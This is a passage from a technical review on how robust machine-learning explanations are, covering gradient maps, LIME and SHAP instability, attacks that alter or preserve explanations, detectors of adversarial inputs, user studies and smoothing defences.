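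Hsieh and colleagues note that a counterfactual points to features that are necessary for the decision but can miss some that are needed to guarantee it. By the duality, a sufficient set has to block every way of changing the class, and a counterfactual shows only one of them. In the two-feature example with a budget of 0.20, the counterfactual "a below 0.4" is correct, but holding a fixed doesn't guarantee the class, because b can change it too.

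### No classifier is robust everywhere

Izza and Marques-Silva argue in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that the usual claims of robustness can't hold for every input. If the features vary continuously, every classifier that predicts at least two classes has adversarial examples for some inputs, however small the allowed perturbation.

This follows from repeated halving. If two inputs have different classes, the point halfway between them differs in class from at least one of them. That gives a new pair half as far apart, and the same step can be repeated on it. If the original inputs are 1 apart, ten steps give two inputs within 0.001 of each other that still have different classes. The argument needs a connected space of inputs, meaning one without gaps. If all the features are categorical, for example, and the allowed perturbation is smaller than one change of category, no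 input has any neighbours and the result doesn't apply.

Their example is a classifier with one feature, trained on five points, with its boundary at about 0.6946. It passes robustness tests at the training points for any budget below 0.0054, because the training point closest to the boundary is at 0.7. For an input at the boundary, however, any nonzero budget can change the class. They also ran an automated solver on 13 image networks with binary weights. In each network, it found two inputs with different classes that were only one brightness step apart, usually within seconds. But for the MNIST networks, one step was 0.61, which is more than half the range if brightness runs from 0 to 1, so those pairs needn't look alike.

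From this they concluded that any classifier declared locally robust "is guaranteed not to be so". That goes too far, because a proof that one scan has no adversarial examples nearby is still true when some other input has them. The theorem doesn't affect sufficient sets either, since each applies to a single input, and Izza and Marques-Silva themselves recommend using verifiers to compute such sets. In the version published in 2025, they call tests at selected points "inconclusive" and acknowledge that most work on robustness implicitly assumes inputs drawn from some distribution.

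That assumption is the basis of another reply. Under the theorem, a boundary must exist somewhere, but real inputs need not lie near it. Yang and colleagues showed for images that the classes in a dataset can be far enough apart for a classifier to be correct throughout the neighbourhood of every example. The boundary then runs through the gap between the classes. Also, a change of class near the boundary is not always a mistake, as the earlier example of the blurred cat or dog showed.

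A designer can also let the classifier decline to answer near the boundary. If the band where it abstains is wider than the perturbation budget, no two neighbouring inputs get different classes. The user gets no answer for inputs in the band and still has to decide what to do with them.

### Inputs that could never occur

A verifier treats every combination of values within the budget as possible, even a monthly repayment that doesn't match the loan. If the only adversarial example relies on such a mismatch, the procedure will keep fixed a feature that never matters in practice.

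For sufficient sets, this error can make the explanation longer than necessary, but the guarantee still holds, because a set that guarantees the class for all inputs also guarantees it for the realistic ones. The same error can invalidate a contrastive set, because the set depends on a single input, and that input may be impossible.

For tabular data, the remedy is to give the verifier the rules that real records obey, so that it checks only inputs that satisfy them. Marques-Silva reviews work on explanations with such constraints. Nobody has comparable rules for what makes an image a natural photograph. One could restrict the test to a distribution learned from data, but Izza and Marques-Silva see no clear way to build a distribution into a verifier, and the learned distribution could be wrong.

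Tests that remove features have the same problem, but worse. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that flags a piece of code as vulnerable. Deleting the 20% of words that a gradient map ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72.33%, and deleting the 20% that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered it by 72.39%. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13%. By this test, random words are the best explanation, probably because code with so many words missing is unlike anything the network was trained on, so the score falls sharply whichever words are deleted.

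This problem is less severe for small perturbations because they barely change the input. Given the earlier distinction between accidents and attacks, any unrealistic inputs they still produce belong in a test against attackers but not in a test of ordinary cases.

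## Why can an explanation change when the class does not?

The class depends only on which score is highest, but many explanations depend on how the scores change around the input, which can differ between two inputs with exactly the same scores. Suppose a classifier has two features, a and b. Its score is the larger of the two, and it answers "yes" when the score is above 0.3. The inputs (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) both score 0.50, so they have the same class and margin, and each feature differs by only 0.01. However, a very small change to the input affects the score only through a at the first input and only through b at the second, so an explanation based on such changes would name a different feature for each.

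At the first input, a small increase in a raises the score, while a small increase in b has no effect. The reverse is true at the second input, so the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

| Explanation | At (0.50, 0.49) | At (0.49, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0.50, 0) | (0, 0.50) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.255, 0.245) | (0.245, 0.255) |

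Integrated gradients also flip, because a is larger than b all along the straight line from the baseline to the first input, and b is larger than a all along the line to the second. Shapley values barely change. At the first input, a adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.01 if b comes first, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.255. Each method computes its own quantity correctly at both inputs.

### From two features to a network

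A single ReLU can produce this behaviour, since the larger of a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b). An image classifier may contain millions of ReLUs, and its output consists of a huge number of linear pieces. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border to the next, while the output stays continuous. A small step across a border can therefore change the explanation a lot while barely changing the score.

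Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, connect this with the number of features. For a small perturbation δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A linear score has H = 0, so its gradient never changes. The simplest score whose gradient can change is a curved function g of one weighted sum, g(w·x), and there each feature's importance changes by the fraction

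(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If an attacker moves every feature in the direction of its weight, the small effects add up to a large w·δ, just as small effects can add up to change the class.

However, this argument explains only why the whole map gets stronger or weaker, not why its pattern changes, because the fraction is the same for every feature. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves rescale every map so that its scores add up to 1, which removes this effect. The pattern can change only if the score combines at least two different weighted sums, as in the larger-of-two example.

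In such networks, the direction that changes the explanation fastest may differ from the one that changes the score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found them nearly perpendicular. Unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions almost always are, so the result mainly shows that the two kinds of fragility are largely unrelated. An attacker can change either the explanation or the class without changing the other.

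### The curvature account

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe the same effect geometrically. With two features, the inputs that get the same score form a contour line, like a line of equal height on a map. With more features, they form a surface. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface, so an attacker can change the gradient and keep the score by moving the input along the surface to a point where it faces another way. The more sharply the surface bends, the less the input has to move. In the example, the contour for a score of 0.50 is a right-angled corner, with one input on each arm.

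Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends. A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R. Moving 0.01 along a circle of radius 10 turns the gradient by 0.06 degrees, but moving 0.01 along a circle of radius 0.01 turns it by 57 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(x′) − n(x)‖ ≤ λ · d(x, x′) ≤ β · C · d(x, x′)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the shortest distance along the surface, λ is the largest curvature nearby, and C depends on the network's weights. The explanation can change by at most the largest nearby curvature times the distance along the surface.

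The number β comes from a smoothed version of the network, which replaces each ReLU with (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)). This function rounds off the ReLU's corner, more gradually when β is small. Smoothing the larger-of-two example gives a gradient at the first input of (1.00, 0.00) with β = 1,000, (0.73, 0.27) with β = 100 and (0.50, 0.50) with β = 1. The two components swap at the second input, so with β = 1 the gradient is almost the same at both inputs.

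The bound covers only gradient maps. It is an upper limit on the change, so a large value doesn't prove that an explanation will change. For an ordinary ReLU network, β is infinite, so the bound sets no limit. Even on a gently curved surface, two images that look alike can be far apart along the surface if it folds back on itself.

### The first experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the perturbation that would change an explanation most without changing the class. They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, classified correctly. One attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Because the network is piecewise linear, its gradient is constant within each piece and can't guide the search. They therefore ran the search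 on a smoothed copy of the network and checked the result on the original.

Random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 8/255 left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. Attacks with the same limit on the change to each pixel value changed the maps far more, though integrated gradients was the most robust of the three. In one picture of a trailer truck, an attack moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck.

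The 30% figure exaggerates what a viewer would notice. Ghorbani and colleagues add that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, since a neighbouring pixel can replace one that drops out of the top 1,000. Under Huang and colleagues' stricter test, random noise changed the map of a typical handwritten digit only about once in 48 tries.

The same team also attacked explanations that name the training images with the most influence on a decision. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, a perturbation of 8/255 left an average of two of the original top five training images in place. For one sunflower picture, the most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, while the network's confidence in the sunflower class increased.

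Dombrowski and colleagues went further and chose the new explanation in advance. They picked two photographs at random and altered the first until its map matched the map of the second, minimising

‖E(x′) − target map‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where E is the explanation, g the network's output and γ sets how much the attack cares about keeping the output steady. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods, on a large network called VGG-16. Every image kept its class, and the output typically changed by only about 0.001. One altered picture produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Three other networks gave comparable results. Dombrowski and colleagues judged the changes to be hardly perceptible from similarity scores and by looking at the images, which is weaker evidence than a test with viewers. But the experiment shows that an unchanged class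 and near-identical probabilities put almost no limit on what a map can look like.

Someone who controls the model can also train it to give an examiner harmless-looking explanations, which is a separate problem from altering an input.

### Why LIME and SHAP vary too

LIME and SHAP explanations can also jump in this way, even though neither method uses the gradient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested both on artificial data with two features. The explanations were steady for a linear classifier but varied significantly between nearby inputs for a two-layer neural network.

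LIME can explain the same input differently each time it runs because it draws a new set of altered copies, as Vascotto and colleagues point out in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*. SHAP has a similar problem when it samples the orders in which to add features, and it is also sensitive to correlated features. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) mentions an earlier test on images in which LIME coloured the same segments differently from one run to the next.

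In the larger-of-two example, suppose LIME draws copies of (0.50, 0.49) from a bell curve with a spread of 0.1 in each feature and fits a linear model that weights every copy equally. With unlimited copies, the coefficients would be about (0.53, 0.47), so a would rank slightly above b. With only 50 copies, b would rank above a by chance in about a third of runs. With 500, this would happen in about one run in nine.

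The width of the sampling also matters. If the spread were 0.001 instead of 0.1, nearly all the copies would lie on the same side of the corner, and LIME would return (1, 0) and flip just as the gradient does. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves more generally, for a variant of LIME, that the explanation can change faster when the model's output is steeper and more slowly when the copies are more widely spread, regardless of the number of features.

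*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) starts instead with a property of the model, the probability that its outputs for two nearby inputs differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. The higher this probability, the stronger the paper's guarantee that SHAP and some related methods will explain nearby inputs similarly. The larger-of-two score always meets the condition because it never changes by more than its inputs do. This accounts for the difference in the first table, because a smooth output is enough to keep exact Shapley values steady, while a steady gradient also requires the slope to change smoothly.

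### Recent results on medical images and security data

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues ran a similar attack on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They tested eight networks and ten explanation methods with a budget of only 2/255, using 100 images per method. Four of the networks were transformers, a newer design that weighs each part of an image against the others.

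They compared the maps using L2 distance, SSIM (which compares fine structure), and a new score they call agreement. Agreement averages each map over blocks of 3×3 pixels, then compares how importance is distributed over the image. SSIM and agreement are both 1 for identical maps, and the table gives their averages for the skin photographs.

| Network | Explanation method | Agreement | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
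| ResNet50 (convolutional) | Gradient map | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| ResNet50 | DeepLIFT | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| ResNet50 | SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| ViT (transformer) | LibraGrad | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| ViT | AttnLRP | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and the last two methods are designed for transformers. AttnLRP was very steady on ViT, but its SSIM fell to 0.71 on another transformer, so stability depends on the model as well as the method.

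Averaging over blocks makes any two evenly speckled maps look alike, so the gradient map's high agreement score is doubtful evidence that it still highlights roughly the same areas, although Repetto and colleagues interpret it that way. A rough calculation with their formula gives about 0.9 for two unrelated maps of pure noise.

Ordinary changes to an image also affected explanations. When Repetto and colleagues reduced the contrast of the skin photographs, the ConvNeXt network's accuracy stayed at 93%, but its Grad-CAM maps had an average SSIM of only 0.60 with the maps for the original photographs. JPEG compression and speckle noise also changed the maps, but they lowered every convolutional network's accuracy by 10 percentage points or more, so some of those explanations changed along with the class.

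*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) tests attacks on security data against XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. One attack estimates the slope of the classifier's output by making tiny changes to the input. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so the estimate is nearly always zero and the attack amounts to random noise. On a set of phishing websites, the attack lowered XGBoost's average accuracy only from 98.1% to 98.0%, but the SHAP scores still changed.

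How far the explanations moved is harder to tell. Rajhans and Khawarey report an index equal to 1 minus the ratio of the average change across all budgets to the change at the largest budget. XGBoost scored 0.11 on the phishing data, so its average change was 89% of its change at the largest budget. Small perturbations therefore did nearly as much as large ones, as expected of a model that changes in jumps. But the index doesn't measure the size of the changes, and would be the same if every change were a hundred times smaller. On a set of encrypted network traffic, under a stronger attack, XGBoost's SHAP scores moved about ten times as far as the random forest's, yet XGBoost still scored as the steadier of the two. The factor of ten isn't a fair comparison either, because the two models' SHAP scores are in different units.

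The experiment shows that a perturbation too weak to change the class XGBoost predicts can still change the reasons that a security analyst sees. The stronger attack cut XGBoost's average accuracy on the phishing data to 36%, so its predictions aren't robust either.

### Is an unstable explanation wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network and not the explanation methods, because a gradient map is still correct for each input taken by itself.

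Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, give an example of why a faithful explanation should sometimes change abruptly between similar inputs. A decision tree first tests whether a feature is below 3. Two inputs that differ only in this feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches but can still end up in the same class. The branches may use entirely different features, in which case an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one of the inputs.

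The case for steady explanations is that people generalise from them. An auditor who sees that gender had little effect on one loan decision wants to know whether it also had little effect on the others. Zhou and colleagues argue that slowly varying explanations make such patterns easier to find.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how badly this kind of reasoning can go wrong, using unaltered reviews. In one film review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 towards a positive verdict. Only 3.1% of more positive words scored at least as high, although a reader might conclude that all of them would. To be right 90% of the time, the reader would have to predict a score anywhere between −0.01 and 1, a range too wide to be useful. The readers were simulated with fixed rules, so the figures measure how unreliable such conclusions would be, not how often real people draw them.

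Both sides have a point, because they want explanations for different purposes. An engineer looking for erratic behaviour needs to see the jump between 2.99 and 3.01. A doctor with a single patient at 3.01 sees only one explanation and cannot know about the jump. Smoothing the explanation would hide the problem from the engineer without making the model any safer for the doctor. It would be more useful to tell the doctor that the explanation applies only to values of 3 and above.

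### Measuring robustness against faithfulness

One way to measure faithfulness is to treat the explanation as a prediction. If a feature attribution φ is right, a perturbation I should change the output by about I·φ. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, from an earlier paper by Yeh and colleagues, which averages the squared error of this prediction:

infidelity = average of [I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]², for I drawn at random in a stated way

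At (0.50, 0.49), the gradient of the larger-of-two score is (1, 0). An even split, (0.5, 0.5), is perfectly robust because it is the same at both inputs. The table compares the two by the square root of their infidelity, which is a typical error in the predicted score.

| Typical perturbation per feature | Error of (1, 0) | Error of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.067 |

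The gradient is exactly right for tiny perturbations, where the even split is poor. For larger ones, the even split is steadier and more accurate, because the perturbations often cross the corner where b takes over. Stability and fidelity are therefore "not strictly opposed", as Sarpong and Commey put it. They report a proof by Yeh and colleagues that, under certain conditions, smoothing an explanation makes it more stable without increasing its infidelity. They see the real conflict as between being faithful at the input and being faithful on average around it.

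That is enough only if the measure uses the perturbations that the user cares about. Too much smoothing can also produce an explanation of a different model. With β = 1, the smoothed version of the larger-of-two score gives 1.19 at the first input, where the true score is 0.50. The smoothed score's gradient hardly changes between the two inputs, but it is not the gradient of the true score.

Researchers can compare explanation methods directly when the model is simple enough for them to know the right explanation. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method, LPI, on two such models, logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME was the most accurate but the least robust. SHAP ranked first on local stability, and LPI ranked first on the other two robustness measures. Three methods on two simple models can't establish a general trade-off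 between accuracy and robustness, but these results show that the most robust method can be less accurate than another.

### Telling an unstable method from an unstable model

The easiest check is to explain the same unaltered input several times with the same model. Any difference between the runs must then come from the explanation method. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) call such differences "instability" in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* and warn that they can mislead analysts or delay their response to an attack. If the differences shrink as the method draws more samples, sampling is the cause. Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing the result with a run that uses many more samples. A method that passes this check can still give a different explanation when the input changes slightly. For example, the gradient gives the same answer every time at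 (0.50, 0.49), but that answer flips at (0.49, 0.50).

A second check is to run the method on a model whose explanation should not change, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did with their linear classifier. LIME and SHAP were steady there, which suggests that their variation on the neural network was related to the network's shape and not just to random sampling.

If the explanation still changes after these checks, an engineer can examine the model directly. For a decision tree, they can compare the paths that the two inputs take. For a network, they can perturb the features that each explanation names and see whether the score responds differently at the two inputs. If it does, the model's behaviour has changed and the explanations should differ. The result can depend on the size of the perturbation. In the larger-of-two example, lowering a by 0.005 reduces the score at the first input and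 has no effect at the second. Lowering a by 0.1 reduces the score by only 0.01 at the first input and still has no effect at the second, so over that distance the model behaves almost the same at both inputs.

Repetto and colleagues' results for SmoothGrad show why the first check is worth doing. On ResNet50, the SSIM between the original and new maps of the skin photographs was 0.62 under attack, 0.62 after a loss of contrast, 0.61 after JPEG compression and 0.61 with speckle noise. It would be odd for four such different changes to have nearly the same effect. SmoothGrad adds random noise of its own, so two maps of the same unaltered photograph will also differ. If their SSIM is also about 0.6, most of the measured change comes from SmoothGrad and very little from the attack.

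## Can an explanation show that an input has been altered?

If a network labels an altered photograph of a car "cat", the explanation for that label should look unusual, because the picture contains no cat. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, hoped to detect altered inputs this way. A small perturbation can reverse the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, but it leaves most of the robust features in place. The explanation for the altered photograph should therefore be partly typical of cars and partly typical of cats.

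Comparing the maps from before and after the attack might show the difference at once, but in practice nobody has the original input, so a detector has to learn what the explanations of ordinary inputs look like.

### Detectors built on attributions

Fidel and colleagues computed SHAP scores for the neurons of a late layer instead of for pixels. In their CIFAR-10 network, this layer has 64 neurons, and each gets one score for each of the ten classes, so every image has a "signature" of 640 numbers. They trained a second network to distinguish the signatures of 19,463 ordinary images from those of 10,134 adversarial examples made by various attacks.

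On new images, the detector gave a randomly chosen adversarial example a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary image 96.6% of the time, and 96.7% of the time for MNIST. The results were about the same (96.5% and 97.3%) on attacks left out of its training. The reported detection rates are high for most attacks even when only 5% of ordinary images raise a false alarm.

*Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes a detector that needs no adversarial examples for training. It learns to reconstruct the gradient maps of ordinary handwritten digits and flags any input whose map it reconstructs badly. It ranked first or second in every comparison with earlier detectors, though all the tests used MNIST.

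### A detector that failed when others tested it

In 2018 Tao and colleagues introduced AmI, a detector of altered inputs for face recognition. AmI finds the neurons that respond to features people recognise, such as eyes and noses, and builds a copy of the network that strengthens those neurons and weakens others. If the copy and the original identify a face differently, AmI flags the input. Tao and colleagues reported detection rates of 85% to 98%, depending on the attack.

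Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reported that AmI detected 0% of his adversarial examples and falsely flagged 9.9% of ordinary images. He attacked only the original network and tried again whenever AmI would have flagged the result. He always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts. That median implies that AmI rejected more than nine in ten attempts, so his result is compatible with the high detection rates that Tao and colleagues reported. An attacker with a copy of the detector can discard the failures in private and submit only the image that passes.

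Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, also found that AmI caught only 19% to 66% of the adversarial examples in their tests with the default settings. They could match the published rates only by adjusting one setting separately for different attacks, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack is coming. They point out that the original test set contained only adversarial examples, so it couldn't reveal false alarms.

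In Ma and Ye's data, one setting of AmI flagged all 1,320 misclassified images in a set made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the network still classified correctly. Ma and Ye credit this setting with a 100% detection rate on three images that the default had missed, but a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. AmI's results also varied with the operating system and software library, although Ma and Ye list at most six images for each combination.

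### Altered images with ordinary explanations

Preserved explanations are extremely rare under random noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, searched for them deliberately on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two large networks. They tested four kinds of explanation:

- Gradient maps.
- CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that uses the activity of a late layer.
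- MASK, which looks for a small region whose replacement by noise lowers the class's score.
- RTS, which trains another network to draw the map.

The attack changed the class to a randomly chosen one in 96% to 100% of trials and kept the maps close to the originals. With MASK, the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) between the regions highlighted before and after an ordinary attack was 0.21, compared with 0.65 when the attack also tried to preserve the explanation. With RTS, it rose from 0.29 to 0.93. On a network that classifies skin lesions, the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four methods. Zhang and colleagues judged the maps by such measures and by eye, but did not test them on users.

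They suggest this is possible because each method captures only one aspect of the network's behavior. They could even give an image a wrong class and an explanation map copied from a picture of a third class.

Integrated gradients might seem safer, because they always add up to the change in output from the baseline. If F is the probability of one fixed class and the attack raises it, then

Σ |IGᵢ(x′) − IGᵢ(x)| ≥ F(x′) − F(x)

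A large rise in the probability therefore forces a large total change in the map. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound but warn that it may be too loose to stop an attack. The bound also applies only when both maps explain the same class, but users normally see a map for the class the network chose. If the network gives the original a 95% probability of "dog" and the altered copy a 95% probability of "cat", the two maps can have the same total, so the bound no longer forces any change.

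A second kind of explanation often reveals that the input has been altered. The table shows the average change in each map for one of the networks (0 means no change).

| Map the user sees | Ordinary attack | Attack preserving gradient map | Attack preserving CAM | Attack preserving MASK | Attack preserving RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
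| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

The attack barely changes the map it was built to preserve, while the other maps mostly change about as much as they do under an ordinary attack. But an attacker who expects two kinds of explanation can try to preserve both, and Zhang and colleagues left that case to later work.

### Why the attacker in a test must know about the detector

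Suppose a detector gives each input a suspicion score s and flags it when s is above a threshold t. An attack that ignores the detector looks only for an input with h(x′) ≠ h(x), so testing with such attacks measures how high a typical adversarial example scores. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for an input that also satisfies s(x′) ≤ t. This attacker needs only one such input, so the attack can succeed even if the detector would flag 99% of adversarial examples.

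Zhang and colleagues tested feature squeezing, a detector that doesn't use explanations. It simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it, and checks whether the network's prediction changes. Smoothing caught about 99% of the images made to preserve MASK or RTS maps. After the researchers adapted the attack to the detector, smoothing caught 16.5% of the images for MASK and 3.4% for RTS, and the maps stayed about as close to the originals as before.

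Fidel and colleagues left this test of their detector to future work. They note that it is not trivial, because an attacker can't follow gradients through the SHAP calculation. That makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Huang and colleagues' genetic algorithm preserved explanations without using gradients, and Carlini evaded AmI without using gradients from the detector. Until someone runs the test, the 96.6% applies only to attackers who don't know the detector exists.

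### A guarantee for classifiers that vote

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, offer what they describe as the first proved protection against preserved explanations. It covers classifiers that show many random subsets of an input's words to a base model and take a majority vote. For an input of d words, the importance of word i to class c is

(1/d) · Pr(the vote is c, given that the subset contains word i)

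An attacker who changes a word can affect only the votes on subsets that contain it. Suppose a review has ten words and the model votes on all 45 pairs, giving 25 votes for "positive" and 20 for "negative". Nine pairs contain the word the attacker changes, and five of those originally received "positive" votes. If the change turns all nine votes "negative", the result becomes 20 to 25 and the class flips. The changed word then ranks at the top of the explanation, because 100% of the votes on its pairs are "negative", compared with an average of 51% for the other words.

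The theorem guarantees that at least a certain number of the changed words appear among the top-ranked ones. The guaranteed share rises as the explanation lists more words and falls as the attacker changes more words. But an unaltered review also has top-ranked words, so an investigator can use the guarantee to decide where to look, but not to determine whether anyone altered the text. The proof doesn't cover ordinary classifiers, and Wang and Jia leave that extension to future work.

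### What people accept

A person might notice an alteration that a detector misses, but explanations can also make wrong labels more convincing. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked a network on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, cutting its accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Five crowd workers then saw each adversarial example with the network's label and said whether the label was relevant. At least four of the five judged the label relevant for 22.01% of the examples. This rose to 30.80% when workers saw only the eight image segments that LIME ranked highest.

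Stock and Cisse present this as a benefit because the explanation makes the network's mistakes easier to understand, but it is a drawback for anyone hoping that users will notice tampering. Some of the accepted labels were reasonable, since many ImageNet photographs show several things. For example, a jeep that the network called "ambulance" after the attack had a red cross on it. In other cases, such as pictures labelled "torch" and "honeycomb", cropping made a wrong label plausible by hiding the rest of the scene. No group saw randomly chosen segments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LIME's choice of segments from that of cropping. By the same four-of-five rule, workers also accepted more than half of the network's mistakes on unaltered photographs.

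Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a network's label was right, without telling them which images were adversarial. Everyone saw the whole image and the network's confidence, and some also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

The network was wrong on every adversarial image, so someone who rejected every label would have scored 100%. On adversarial ImageNet photographs, people who saw similar training images did best, with 75.07% correct, about 4 percentage points more than those who saw only the network's confidence. Heat maps did no better than the training images. On adversarial photographs of dogs, both training images and heat maps tended to make people agree with the wrong breed. The heat maps often marked a broad part of the dog's body, which could support almost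 any breed.

### What the person sees and knows

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, provide a framework for such cases. The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that a person judges only the input. If the person also sees the predicted class, an obviously wrong class can reveal the attack, provided the person has time to act. An explanation gives the person something else to check, but it also gives an attacker a way to justify the wrong class.

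| Class | Explanation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Misleading | A rejected loan applicant tries to fix the wrong problem |
| Wrong | Fits the wrong class | The mistake becomes more convincing |
| Wrong | Fits some third class | The person will probably notice the mismatch |
| Wrong | Fits the true class | Familiar reasons may reassure the person, especially if they could support either class |

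Which of these attacks can work depends on the person's expertise. Any of them can deceive someone who knows nothing about the task. To deceive someone with moderate knowledge, the explanation has to fit the visible features or the stated class, and for someone who knows only part of the subject, it has to be convincing on that part. Experts recognise a wrong class or explanation, so an attacker has to rely on ambiguity, for example by drawing attention to a second object in the picture. Vadillo and colleagues add that experts also make mistakes, and that an attack could make the model confirm a doctor's wrong diagnosis.

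They ran no experiments, but the user studies fit the framework. Explanations helped people judge everyday objects and misled them about dog breeds, which few knew well. The red cross on the jeep is an example of ambiguity.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, report a parallel finding for language models, though with unaltered inputs. They asked 205 people to rate from 1 to 7 their trust in answers to test questions, each shown with an explanation written by a language model. People distinguished right from wrong answers much better when they said their trust rested on their own knowledge than when they said it rested on the explanation. Those relying on the explanation rated wrong answers 4.53 on average and right answers 4.59, while the averages for those relying on their own knowledge were 4.47 and 5.76. The team had removed the least convincing explanations beforehand,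 so unfiltered ones might persuade less well.

### How much an odd or ordinary explanation proves

An odd explanation is evidence of tampering only if it is more common among altered inputs than among ordinary ones. How likely it is that an input with an odd explanation has been altered also depends on how common tampering is. Suppose a detector flags 90% of altered inputs and 5% of ordinary ones. If one input in ten is altered, 67% of the flagged inputs are altered. If only one in a thousand is altered, the share falls to 1.8%, because among 100,000 inputs the detector flags 90 altered ones and 4,995 ordinary ones.

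Harmless causes, such as noise in the image or the random sampling in LIME, can also produce odd explanations. An odd explanation is therefore stronger evidence that the input was altered if it persists when the user runs the method again and if ordinary noise rarely produces anything like it.

An ordinary explanation is reassuring only if the attacker didn't plan for the detector. Among the 100,000 inputs, the detector misses 10 of the 100 altered ones, so an unflagged input has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being altered. If the attacker knows about the detector and gets all 100 past it, the chance is about 1 in 950. This is slightly higher than the 1 in 1,000 chance before anyone looked at an explanation, because the detector removed only unaltered inputs from the pool.

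## What makes explanations more robust?

On small photographs, one of the best defences against attacks on explanations is ordinary adversarial training, even though its objective doesn't include explanations. It lowers the classifier's accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. Other defences average an explanation over noisy copies of the input, or smooth the network. These can make accidental changes to explanations much rarer, so an odd explanation becomes better evidence of tampering. However, an attacker can often still find a nearby input with a very different explanation.

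### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad steadies a gradient map by averaging it over copies of the input with random noise η added:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + η), for η drawn from a bell curve with spread σ in each feature

In the earlier larger-of-two example, SmoothGrad behaves much like LIME. With σ = 0.1, it gives (0.53, 0.47) at the first input and (0.47, 0.53) at the second, but with σ = 0.001 it flips just as the plain gradient does. To prevent this, the noise has to be wide compared with the perturbations an attacker might use.

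Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, turned this kind of averaging into a guarantee about the top k features. In the simplest version, each noisy copy votes for the pixels that rank highest in its own map. Let pᵢ be the share of copies that vote for pixel i, and let Φ⁻¹ convert a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A perturbation of L2 length r can move Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) by at most r/σ. Pixel i therefore stays ahead of pixel j as long as

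r < (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(pⱼ)]

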